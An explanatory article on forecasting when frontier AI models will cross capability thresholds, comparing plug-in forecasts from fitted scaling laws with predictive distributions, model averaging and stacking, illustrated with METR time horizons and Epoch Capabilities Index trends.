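# Forecasting when frontier AI models will cross capability thresholds: predictive distributions and fitted scaling laws

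## Capability thresholds, evaluation results and the two ways of forecasting them

Capability forecasting means estimating how an AI model will perform on tests before the model exists. It matters most to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and to the governments that regulate them. Both have set capability levels at which the developer must secure a model better, report it or reconsider releasing it. These precautions take time to prepare, so someone has to judge in advance when a model will reach those levels.

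Suppose a developer has promised to guard its models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief would copy) much more heavily once a model can do a month of a skilled programmer's work unaided. The security work takes eight months, and the next model will be ready for testing in eight months. If the developer waits for the test results and the model has reached the threshold, the model will go eight months without the promised protection, but if the developer starts the work today, it may spend a great deal of money preparing for a model that falls well short.

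A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires some action. A *committed decision* is a developer's advance promise to take a particular action if a model crosses the threshold. An *evaluation result* is the recorded outcome of testing a model, such as passes and failures on a set of tasks or a score on a benchmark (a standard collection of test questions). Thresholds concern ability, but forecasters can only check their forecasts against results, which may not match ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of ability.

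### The curves that forecasters fit

Most forecasts start from a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to compute, data, size or release date. The usual form is a power law:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and L is loss, the error that training reduces. The constant a sets the scale, b sets how quickly the loss falls, and c is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues popularized such laws for language models in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues revised them in 2022. The power law is still the most common choice for extrapolation, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

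Loss is of little use for defining a threshold, so a forecast must also relate loss or general ability to a test score. This relationship is usually S-shaped (a *sigmoid*). Weak models fail nearly every question, and modest improvements barely raise their scores. Scores climb quickly in the middle range and flatten again near 100%. Some researchers leave out loss and model the score as a sigmoid function of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this for frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and finds that a sigmoid describes them about as well as a more flexible curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a sigmoid with two inputs, compute and the amount of hint given with each question.

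An *item response model* uses the same shape to measure ability. It estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from passes and failures. The method comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. In the simplest version, the chance of a pass depends only on ability minus difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal and higher when ability is greater. Two AI models that have never taken the same test can still be placed on one scale, provided that other models' results link the tests. The scale has no natural zero, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so whoever fits the model has to set the zero by convention.

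The *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies this idea to whole benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's overview of the index. An AI model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(s(A − D)), where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is a slope and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-curve. The slope matters for forecasting because it determines how much a model's ability must rise to lift its expected score. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same difficulty. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models carry no uncertainty and every other model's position is relative to them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version by least squares, which gave one best value for each quantity.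 The present version gives each ability a probability distribution, and Epoch publishes its mean with a 90% interval.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To find a task's length, METR times software engineers on it, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid human time and use an expert's estimate instead. The AI model then tries every task several times, and METR (2026) fits the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the human time, p is the model's chance of success, and h and β are estimated for each model. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the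 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can run on its own, and that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Neither measure uses release dates. Forecasters add the trend afterwards by plotting the estimates against release date and fitting a line. Ho and colleagues find that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on their original scale. For time horizons, the line is straight on a logarithmic axis, so growth is exponential with a constant doubling time. Using the task suite it introduced in January 2026, METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of about 197 days over the whole record and about 131 days for models from 2023 onwards. *Artificial General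 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that both Epoch and METR regularly extrapolate in this way. It describes the relationship between measurable scores and general intelligence as unclear.

### Two forecasts from one trend

A *plug-in forecast* inserts the best-fitting parameter values into one curve and treats them as known. Suppose the threshold is a 50% horizon of one month of work, which METR counts as 167 working hours. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Going from 12 to 167 hours takes about 3.8 doublings, since log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8. If each doubling takes 197 days, the total is a little over two years and the forecast is early 2028, while 131 days per doubling gives about sixteen months and a forecast of mid-2027.

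Both doubling times come from the same organisation's data, and neither is a mistake. They differ only because the fits start in different years. The resulting forecast dates are eight months apart, which is as long as the entire building time in the example above.

A *predictive distribution* is a probability distribution over a result not yet seen, given the results seen so far. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one that Cotra, who now works at METR, made in January 2026 for the longest 50% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra set the median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

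Those figures give a *crossing probability*, the probability that a threshold is crossed by a given date or by a given model. It was about 20% for a threshold at 40 hours and about 80% for one at 15 hours. With only the plug-in figure of just under 20 hours, the forecast would have been no for 40 hours and yes for 15. A developer might, for example, pay for the cheap early stages of the security work if the chance of crossing were 20%, but would have no reason to if the forecast were simply no.

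Cotra reached that spread by judgement. A formal method calculates a spread by averaging the forecasts from many plausible parameter values and several rival curves, weighting each by how well it accounts for the data. The next section gives the mathematics. With either approach, the distribution can be badly wrong because it is too narrow, or because it is wide enough but in the wrong place.

### Four sources of error

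Test noise is the most visible source of uncertainty. METR's intervals have historically spanned about a factor of two in each direction, and they widen as models improve because few tasks in the suite are long enough to be hard for them. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With 131-day doublings, the plug-in calculation puts the crossing twenty-one months after the model's release at the low end of that interval and six months after at the high end. Repeating the same tasks reduces the noise less than it would if the attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, while METR's curve with independent attempts would predict about 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation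 and found that it widened the horizons' intervals by 14% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. Noise of this kind affects an estimate of a model's current position more than the slope of a long trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) documents a further source of noise, which is that benchmark versions and testing procedures change over the years.

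Parameter uncertainty remains even if the forecaster has picked the right curve, because a finite set of results can't determine the curve's constants exactly. Its effect grows the further ahead the forecast extends. Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year has a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, that interval becomes 1.35 to 2.0 units, a spread larger than a year's progress at the estimated rate.

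Forecasters also have to choose a *curve family*, a set of curves with the same formula and different parameters, such as all exponentials. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid, which eventually levels off, to METR's data. METR objects that the data show no slowdown, and that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can move the fitted ceiling almost anywhere. This is a fair reason to distrust the fitted ceiling, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling, and choosing an exponential also requires an assumption about the unobserved part of the curve. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem with training curves, where a flat stretch may mean that the model has stopped improving or that the steep part has yet to begin. Growth could also be faster than exponential. METR notes that in one published model of AI timelines,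 the parameter that controls this can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

A change in how models are made can break a trend that was sound when it was fitted. Ho and colleagues tested what their method would have predicted in September 2024, just before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that advanced the frontier after that cut-off was a reasoning model. They chose the date because it was the worst one for their method, so the error is weak evidence of how often such breaks happen. When they estimated a breakpoint from the data, it fell in April 2024, with progress about 1.95 times as fast afterwards.

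A predictive distribution within a single curve family accounts for parameter uncertainty and, if the forecaster has modelled it properly, test noise. Averaging over several families accounts for uncertainty about the choice of curve only to the extent that the true curve resembles one of those included. The forecast allows for a break in the trend only if the forecaster adds that possibility, and Lee and colleagues mostly chose not to, although their method is fully Bayesian. When the last observed stretch of a curve is falling in the ordinary way, their method assumes that it will continue to do so. They argue that almost anything could happen at an unexpected break, and that allowing for one makes the forecasts too vague to be accurate. They may well be right about accuracy on training curves, but their method leaves out the case that matters most to a developer worried about another jump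 as large as the one reasoning models brought.

### Grading a forecast that gives probabilities

One result rarely proves a probability forecast wrong, so forecasters grade such forecasts over many results. *Coverage* is the share of results that fall inside a forecast's intervals, and it should be close to the intervals' stated probability. If someone gives ten 90% intervals and only six results land inside, coverage is 60%. If the results were independent, well-calibrated intervals would do that badly only about once in eighty tries. But successive AI models are not independent. A jump that takes one release outside its interval will probably do the same to the next few, so ten misses may all come from one unexpected jump. High coverage also doesn't make a forecast useful, because very wide intervals can achieve it easily. For example, an interval from one minute to a thousand years will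 contain every time horizon for a long time.

A *proper scoring rule* closes that loophole. It is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports true beliefs. For a yes-or-no event with stated probability p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. The log score is −ln(p) if it happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower is better for both. Suppose five models come out in turn and one of them crosses a threshold. Three forecasters each gave the same crossing probability every time:

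| Stated probability of crossing | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 0% | 0.200 | infinite |

The bottom row shows a plug-in forecast whose curve stays below the threshold, with no uncertainty attached. Its Brier score is almost the same as that of the 1% forecast, but the log score penalizes it far more heavily because the forecaster had ruled out the event, and it happened. Forecasters gain nothing under either rule by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. If the real chance is 20%, for example, the expected Brier score is 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p², which is lowest at p = 0.2.

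Nguyen and Fithian use both scores to compare curves on METR tasks that the curves had not been fitted to. They also rely on the result that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mixture of simple scores, one for each cut-off q. Under the score for q, a forecaster who gave the event a probability above q loses q points if it doesn't happen, and one who gave it a probability below q loses 1 − q points if it does. If q is the crossing probability at which a developer starts building its safeguards, these losses are the penalties for false alarms and misses. When q is 0.2, the penalty for a miss is four times the penalty for a false alarm, and a miss presumably should carry the larger penalty when the capability is dangerous.

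### What "replacing" the plug-in forecast could mean

In practice, predictive distributions come from fitted curves. Lee and colleagues produce theirs with a neural network, but they train it on synthetic curves whose segments come from the power-law family and its relatives. Cotra began with METR's doubling time. The quantities that people forecast also come from parametric models, which have a fixed formula and a few numbers to estimate. An Epoch score is one of the numbers in an item response model, and a time horizon is one of the numbers in a logistic curve.

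METR has tried to estimate horizons with methods that assume much less than the logistic curve does, such as a rolling average of success rates. Within the range of tasks it has tested, some of them predict about as well as the curve. But a rolling average can't be extended beyond the last data point, which is where a threshold that no model has crossed lies. Forecasting a date for that threshold therefore requires assuming some shape for the trend.

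A developer could therefore give up plug-in forecasts without giving up parametric models. It could still fit power laws, S-curves and exponentials, but it would not act on any single curve with its best-fitting parameters. The question is whether it can instead base committed decisions on a distribution over future evaluation results, averaged over parameters and rival curves, when each new evaluation will change that distribution.

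## The theory of predicting results instead of estimating parameters

Time horizons and Epoch scores are parameters, which nobody observes directly. Some statisticians have argued for decades that parameters are only aids to calculation, and that forecasters should give probabilities for results that people will eventually observe. The mathematics behind this view goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), a paper on the logic of probability and its subjective sources.

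### How a judgement about order produces a parameter

A forecaster treats a sequence of results as *exchangeable* when every reordering of the same results has the same probability. Suppose an AI model is about to try three tasks that look equally hard. A forecaster with no way to tell the tasks apart will give fail-pass-pass the same probability as pass-fail-pass or pass-pass-fail. De Finetti's representation theorem, as Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, states it, covers a forecaster who would take this view of an endless sequence of such tasks. The probability of any particular run of N results with s passes must then have the form

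P(results) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(N − s) dF(θ)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 and F is a probability distribution over it. These are the probabilities of someone who draws a pass rate θ from F and then lets every task succeed with that chance, independently of the others. In the long run the share of passes settles at θ. So θ is a parameter and F is a prior, and the forecaster has acquired both after judging nothing except that the order of the results doesn't matter. De Finetti regarded the parameter as a mathematical fiction, Poirier explains, useful for organizing beliefs about results.

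The theorem holds approximately for finite sequences, such as the results of a test suite. If K results could have come from a longer exchangeable sequence of N results, the error in the formula is at most 2K/N. For ten results out of a possible thousand, that limit is 0.02.

Because the forecaster doesn't know θ, each result gives information about the next. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that this dependence is how the mathematics represents learning. It doesn't require the tasks to affect one another physically. A forecaster who treated the results as fully independent would never change the forecast, no matter how many evaluations they saw.

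A plug-in forecast discards much of this. Suppose an AI model has failed ten out of ten tasks of one kind. The best-fitting pass rate is zero, so the plug-in probability of a pass is zero on the eleventh task and on each of the next thousand. Bayes judged every possible number of passes equally likely before seeing any results. That makes F flat, and the probability of a pass after ten failures is then 1/12, or about 8%. Jeffreys's prior gives 4.5%, and Haldane's gives zero. Statisticians have proposed all three priors as neutral starting points, so with only ten results the predictive forecast still depends a good deal on the forecaster's choice of prior.

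### Geisser's complaint

De Finetti's theorem shows that a forecaster could do without parameters. Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, argued that statisticians should mostly predict results instead of estimating parameters. He objected that statisticians turned clients' loosely worded questions about their data into questions about parameters, even when the parameters were "completely artificial constructs". He made exceptions for physical constants such as the speed of light, which people can at least try to measure, and for totals over a finite population, which they could in principle count.

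Part of the complaint about estimating parameters was that statisticians couldn't be held accountable for their estimates, because nobody can check an estimate of something unobservable. A client can check a statistician's predictions by holding back some of the data and comparing them with it.

By this standard, "a 50% time horizon of one month" is a poor way to word a threshold because it names a parameter of a logistic curve. "Passes at least 25 of these 50 month-long tasks" would be better because anyone could observe the result, and two forecasters who disagreed about the curve could still agree on whether a model had crossed. The drawback is that somebody has to build fifty month-long tasks, whereas an estimated horizon lets evaluators use results from shorter ones. Forecasters also still need the horizon, or something like it, to work out beforehand how likely a crossing is.

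### Parameter uncertainty as missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, ask why anyone is uncertain about a parameter in the first place. Their answer is that some of the data are missing. Someone who had seen every result in the endless sequence could simply calculate the pass rate. They turn this idea into a procedure called *predictive resampling*:

1. Work out the predictive distribution for the next result from the n real results.
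2. Draw an imaginary result from it.
3. Add the imaginary result to the data as if it were real, and update the predictive distribution.
4. Repeat the drawing and updating until the data set is very large, then calculate the parameter from it and write the value down.
5. Go back to the n real results and start again, several thousand times.

The recorded values form the *martingale posterior*, a probability distribution for the parameter. Constructing it requires only a rule for predicting the next result, not a prior or a formula for the likelihood.

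In their simplest example, the data are ten draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The usual Bayesian calculation estimates the mean at 1.84, and the predictive distribution for the eleventh draw, the first imaginary one, has variance 1 + 1/11. If that draw is 3.0, the estimate rises to 1.94, and the next draw comes from a distribution centred on 1.94. Each new draw gets less weight than the one before, so the estimate eventually settles, at a different value in each run. After 1,000 imaginary draws, the estimates from different runs have almost exactly the spread of the textbook posterior for the mean, a standard deviation of about 0.30. Doob proved in 1949 that the match is exact in the limit of infinitely many draws.

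Within one Bayesian model, uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about unseen data. A forecaster who calculates a posterior for the parameter and averages over it gets the same predictive distribution as one who never mentions the parameter. The plug-in forecast differs from both because it in effect skips the update in step 3. If every imaginary draw came from a normal distribution centred at 1.84, every endless run would average 1.84, and the uncertainty about the mean would vanish.

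It takes surprisingly little to bring the uncertainty back. Fong and Yiu (2024), in *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors*, draw each imaginary result from the plug-in distribution but then adjust the estimate. For a normal mean, the adjustment is

θ_N = θ_(N−1) + (Y_N − θ_(N−1))/N

where Y_N is the imaginary result just drawn. Starting from ten real results, the settled values have a standard deviation of about 0.31, close to the Bayesian figure. So a plug-in distribution does little harm as one step in a longer simulation. The harm comes from holding the estimate fixed. The forecast of the very next result is still a plug-in forecast under this scheme, though, and to widen it the forecaster has to average over the settled values.

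### Why successive frontier models are not exchangeable

Suppose three successive AI models have time horizons of one hour, four hours and twelve hours. Before seeing the results, anyone who follows the field would have thought that order far more likely than twelve, four, one. Developers generally train each model with more compute and better methods than the last, and they apply much of what they learn from one to the next. A forecast of a threshold date depends on the order of the models, so shuffling them would destroy information the forecast needs.

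Results within a single evaluation come closer to exchangeability, at least among tasks of similar length. For results of several types, de Finetti introduced *partial exchangeability*, in which order doesn't matter within a type but the types differ. Fortini and Petrone quote the example of two coins. If the coins look almost alike, the forecaster can learn something about one from tosses of the other, though less directly than from its own tosses. When there are infinitely many types, each prediction typically concerns a new one, and the information is "exclusively" indirect. The same is true of a forecast for an unreleased frontier model, because nobody has yet seen any results of its type.

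To use indirect information, the forecaster has to specify how the types are related. Fortini and Petrone describe a drug trial in which several hospitals give patients the same treatment. The hospitals' labels carry no information, so the hospitals are exchangeable. If each hospital gives a different dose, the hospitals are no longer exchangeable, and the statistician has to assume that similar doses have similar effects, or make the stronger assumption of a curve relating dose to effect. In capability forecasting, release date corresponds to dose, so predicting next year's model is like predicting the effect of a dose higher than any hospital has tried.

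De Finetti's theorem doesn't supply that curve. Poirier lists symmetry judgements that lead to the normal, Poisson, exponential and other familiar distributions, but says that the usual extensions to regression specify the dependence on other variables in an ad hoc way. No judgement about reordering would lead a forecaster to choose a straight line over a sigmoid.

Martingale posteriors have the same problem. Fong and colleagues require that, given the data so far, every later result has the same predictive distribution, and they leave time series and other structured data for future work. A sequence of models that keep improving violates this requirement. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) relaxes it by letting the predictive distribution shift from one future result to the next, as long as the expected shifts have a finite sum. A steady upward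 trend doesn't meet this condition either, because it shifts the distribution by the same amount with every release, so the sum is infinite. Both papers also use predictions mainly to infer parameters, whereas a developer wants the predictions themselves.

In practice, forecasters subtract a curve in release date and assume that the residuals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This is a strong assumption. It requires the right shape of curve and constant scatter around it, and it rules out runs of related errors, such as those that followed the arrival of reasoning models.

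### A straight line through six models

Suppose six AI models were released at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 years. A forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of their ability and finds a residual standard deviation of 0.5. The forecaster wants to predict whether a single model released at year 3 will cross a threshold 1 unit above the line at that date.

The plug-in calculation treats the line and the scatter as known. The threshold is two standard deviations above the line, and about 2% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

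The predictive calculation keeps the same line but allows for the fact that six points can't determine it exactly. The scale of the forecast becomes

s √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 0.5 × √(1 + 1/6 + 4/2.8) ≈ 0.81

where s is the residual standard deviation, n is the number of models, x is the date of the forecast and x̄ is the average release date. The 1 under the root is the scatter of the new model around the true line, 1/6 comes from uncertainty about the line's height, and 4/2.8 comes from uncertainty about its slope. (Geisser gives the version for data with no trend, where the sum is just 1 + 1/N.) The slope accounts for more than half of the total variance, mostly because year 3 is so far from the middle of the data.

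On this scale the threshold is only 1.24 units above the line. The forecaster estimated the scatter from the same six points used to fit the line's two constants, so the right distribution is a Student t with four degrees of freedom. It gives a crossing probability of about 14%, compared with about 11% for a normal distribution, because it has heavier tails.

The predictive probability is six times the plug-in probability, though both come from the same data and the same fitted line. Ordinary regression software reports the corresponding prediction interval, and a Bayesian analysis gives the same answer with flat priors on the line's height, its slope and the logarithm of the scatter. The gap widens as the forecast reaches further ahead. If the forecast were for year 5 and the threshold were still 1 unit above the line, the plug-in probability would stay at 2%, while the predictive probability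 would be about 24%.

In the plug-in forecast, the results of two models released at year 3 are independent, but in the predictive forecast they have a correlation of about 0.61, because an error in the slope would affect both. A developer planning several releases therefore can't find the probability that all of them stay below the threshold by multiplying their separate probabilities.

Suppose a seventh model comes out at year 2.4. If it lands exactly on the line, refitting lowers the predictive crossing probability from 14% to about 8%. If it lands 0.7 above the line, a good but unremarkable result, the probability rises to about 22%. The plug-in probability starts at 2% and falls to about 1% in the first case but rises to about 13% in the second.

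The predictive probability is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. As long as the forecaster's assumptions hold, its expected value after the seventh result is still 14%, so the forecaster can't expect to revise it in a particular direction. The plug-in probability lacks this property. Under the predictive distribution, the seventh model has about an 18% chance of landing at least 0.7 above the line, and every such result would raise the plug-in probability to at least 13%. Those cases alone contribute 2.4 percentage points to its expected next value, which is more than its present value of 2.3%, so a developer who relies on it should expect to revise it upwards.

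### Averaging over rival curves

All of that took the straight line for granted. To allow for several curves, write M for a curve family, θ for its parameters, D for the results so far and y for the result to be forecast. The rules of probability allow the forecaster to split the probability of y according to which curve is right:

p(y|D) = Σ p(M|D) p(y|M, D)

The last factor is the predictive distribution within one curve family. Splitting it again, this time by parameter value, gives

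p(y|D) = Σ p(M|D) ∫ p(y|θ, M) p(θ|M, D) dθ

which is the formula for *Bayesian model averaging*. The integral is what turned 2% into 14% above, and the sum does the same job for the choice of curve. (The step assumes that, once the curve and its parameters are known, past results say nothing further about y.)

Bayes' rule gives the weights. The weight p(M|D) is proportional to p(M), the curve's prior probability, times p(D|M), the probability that the curve gave to the whole data set before anyone saw it. That second quantity is also a product of forecasts:

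p(D|M) = p(y₁|M) × p(y₂|y₁, M) × p(y₃|y₁, y₂, M) × …

Each factor is the probability, or probability density, of one result under the curve, given only the earlier results. The logarithm of the product is the curve's total log score. A curve's weight therefore depends on how well its one-step-ahead forecasts scored.

Suppose a sigmoid that is about to level off gives a crossing probability of 5%, and an exponential gives 60%.

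| Weight on the 5% curve | Weight on the 60% curve | Averaged crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | about 12% |
| 50% | 50% | about 33% |
| 12% | 88% | about 53% |

Weights of 88:12 correspond to a difference of about 2 in total log score, or about a third per model over six models. A couple of lucky results could easily produce that difference. The averaged figure may fairly summarize what the forecaster believes, but it moves mostly because the weights change, and six results are too few to determine the weights well.

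Priors on the parameters make this problem worse. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter that almost certainly lies between −1 and 1. Normal priors with standard deviations of 10 and 100 are both practically flat over that range. Switching from the first to the second hardly affects the curve's fit or its forecasts, but it divides the curve's weight relative to other curves by about ten. This is because the wider prior spreads the curve's earliest forecasts over such a large range that any outcome gets a low probability.

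In the example above, widening one prior in the exponential would shift the weights from equal to about 91:9 in favor of the sigmoid and lower the crossing probability from 33% to 10%. Widening one in the sigmoid instead would raise the probability to 55%. A sigmoid's ceiling is prone to this problem because data from the rising part of the curve barely constrain it, and reasonable people could choose very different priors for it.

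Bayesian model averaging can fail to favor the true curve even when that curve is among the candidates. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, the candidates were fifteen regressions of increasing size, and the largest was the true one. With enough data, almost every method they tried put its weight on the right regression, but Bayesian model averaging did not, because of the priors on the coefficients.

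### Stacking, for when every curve is wrong

Statisticians call a problem *M-closed* if the process that generates the data is one of the candidate models. It is *M-complete* if the forecaster could write that process down but uses simpler models for convenience, and *M-open* if nobody can write it down. Progress in AI is surely M-open, and nobody thinks that ability exactly follows a straight line or a sigmoid in release date.

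Bayesian model averaging behaves badly here as data accumulate. It weights each candidate by the probability that it is the true one, assuming one of them is, and with enough data nearly all the weight goes to the candidate that is least wrong. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and eight candidates whose means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Each observation favours 3 over 4 by an average of 0.1 in log score. After fifty observations, that adds up to odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of 3, even though the true mean is 3.4.

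The method is also sensitive to duplicates. As Yao and colleagues added copies of the candidate with mean 4, their combined weight grew and the forecasts got worse. A forecaster who lists three slightly different exponentials and one sigmoid, with equal prior probabilities and about equally good fits, unintentionally gives exponential growth three quarters of the weight. In the two-curve example, that would raise the crossing probability from 33% to 46%.

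Their remedy is *stacking*, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast best at predicting data left out of the fit. The weights w maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ means all the results except the i-th, and the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Any proper scoring rule can take the place of the logarithm. The idea of leaving out one result at a time is close to Geisser's "sample reuse", and Yao and colleagues extended it from single-number predictions to whole distributions.

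Bayesian and stacking weights can differ widely. Suppose curve A gives six of ten left-out results a density of 0.4 and the other four a density of 0.1, while curve B does the reverse. If these densities are treated as fixed forecasts, the Bayesian weights are in the ratio 4⁶ to 4⁴, or 16 to 1, so curve A gets 94% of the weight. Stacking gives it 67%. With sixty results against forty, the Bayesian odds for curve A are about a trillion to one, but stacking still gives it 67%, because each curve is still useful for results that the other predicts badly. If curve A's crossing probability is 5% and curve B's is 60%, the stacked forecast is 23% in both cases, while the Bayesian forecast is 8% after ten results and 5% after a hundred.

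Duplicates don't affect stacking in theory, and the priors matter far less. But Yao and colleagues found that its weights were unstable when data were scarce, and that leave-one-out scores were poor estimates of accuracy on new data when there were fewer than five results per parameter. A straight line with unknown scatter has three parameters, so by this standard it needs at least fifteen results, far more than six frontier models provide.

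Trends raise a further difficulty, because predicting the result of the model released at year 0.8 from the other results means filling a gap between known points. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) makes the same point about time series in general, that leaving out one result at a time tests interpolation. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) say in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* that the resulting scores overstate forecasting accuracy, since later results help to predict earlier ones. They recommend predicting each result only from those before it. That is the right test for a threshold forecast, but it leaves fewer results to score. If the forecaster needs three models to fit a line and its scatter, only three of the six results remain for choosing the weights. With so few, equal weights may well be more sensible.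 Later analysts faced the same question when stacking METR's data.

*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that, with enough data, stacking is the best Bayesian choice of prediction in M-complete problems. The proof doesn't extend to M-open problems, where there is no specified truth for the predictions to converge towards. Earlier researchers had nevertheless used stacking on such problems with good results.

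### The curve that nobody listed

The weights always add up to 1 over the curves on the list, so a weighted average of 5% and 60% must lie between them. If the real trend follows a third curve that is not on the list and would put the probability at 95%, no choice of weights can produce that forecast. Yao and colleagues' normal example has the same limitation. A 60:40 mixture of the candidates with means 3 and 4 has the right mean of 3.4, but its variance is 1.24 instead of 1, and no other mixture of the eight candidates recovers the true distribution either.

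This is a serious objection to trusting an averaged forecast too much, but it doesn't support the plug-in forecast, whose list has only one entry. The objection also applies to networks that learn to output predictive distributions, because the synthetic curves in their training data serve as the list.

Yao and colleagues would ideally replace the list of separate curves with a larger model that contains each one as a special case. For the six AI models, the forecaster could add a curvature term to the straight line, so that growth might speed up or slow down. If the best-fitting curvature were exactly zero, the central forecast wouldn't change, but the crossing probability at year 3 would rise from 14% to about 35%. This is because six points leave the curvature very uncertain, and the forecast multiplies that curvature by the squared distance from the middle of the data.

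That is a larger change than the one from the plug-in forecast to the predictive one. It also makes the forecast nearly uninformative, since half of the probability now lies more than 1.7 units from the line. The calculation puts a flat prior on the curvature, and a forecaster who thought strong curvature unlikely would get a probability between 14% and 35%. With the expanded model, forecasters have to argue about a prior instead of about which curves to list. This is some improvement, because a prior on curvature can make a sudden acceleration unlikely without making it impossible.

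Another response is to use a prediction rule that doesn't require a list of curves. The simplest is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Fong and colleagues treat as a special case of predictive resampling. It draws each imaginary result from the results already seen. Applied to raw scores, it gives zero probability to any model beating the record, so it is useless for a threshold that nothing has crossed. Battiston and Cappello bring in smoother rules, such as kernel estimators and a version of random forests, which can produce values between and slightly beyond the observed ones. But these rules still need the sequence to become exchangeable eventually, and a forecaster who first subtracts a trend to meet that condition has to choose a curve for the trend.

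A forecaster can also reserve some probability for the possibility that none of the listed curves is right. If the listed curves average 33% and the reserve is 10%, the overall crossing probability lies between 29% and 39%, depending on what the unlisted curve would predict. The reserve cannot move the answer by more than its own size, so the forecaster can report the whole range without assuming a shape for the unlisted curve.

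Bayes' rule can't update the reserve for unlisted curves, because an unspecified curve doesn't define a probability for the data. If every listed curve repeatedly assigns new results a low probability, the forecaster has good reason to increase the reserve, but no formula for how much. The forecaster must also set its starting size by judging how often trends in AI break, and one well-documented break, the arrival of reasoning models, is very little evidence for estimating that rate.

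## Held-out tests on training runs and benchmark scores

Forecasters have to choose which curves to average, how wide to make the priors and how much probability to reserve for a curve that nobody listed. Theory doesn't determine these choices, but held-out tests can show how well particular ones have worked. In a held-out test, researchers hide part of a finished record, give each forecasting method the rest and score its predictions against the hidden results. Training runs suit these tests well because developers measure a model's loss or accuracy at regular *checkpoints* during training, and thousands of these records are public.

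### Predicting the rest of a training run

Averaging over curve families began in deep learning as a way to save computing time. In *Speeding Up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks by Extrapolation of Learning Curves*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) fitted a weighted combination of curve families to the first part of a training run. They sampled many plausible sets of parameters, instead of keeping only the best one, to estimate the probability that the run would eventually beat the best result so far. If that probability was low enough, they stopped the run. Their rule therefore used a crossing probability, with the previous record as the threshold, though wrongly abandoning one run is far less serious than a mistake about a dangerous capability. Lee and colleagues credit them with the first Bayesian method for extrapolating the training curves of deep networks.

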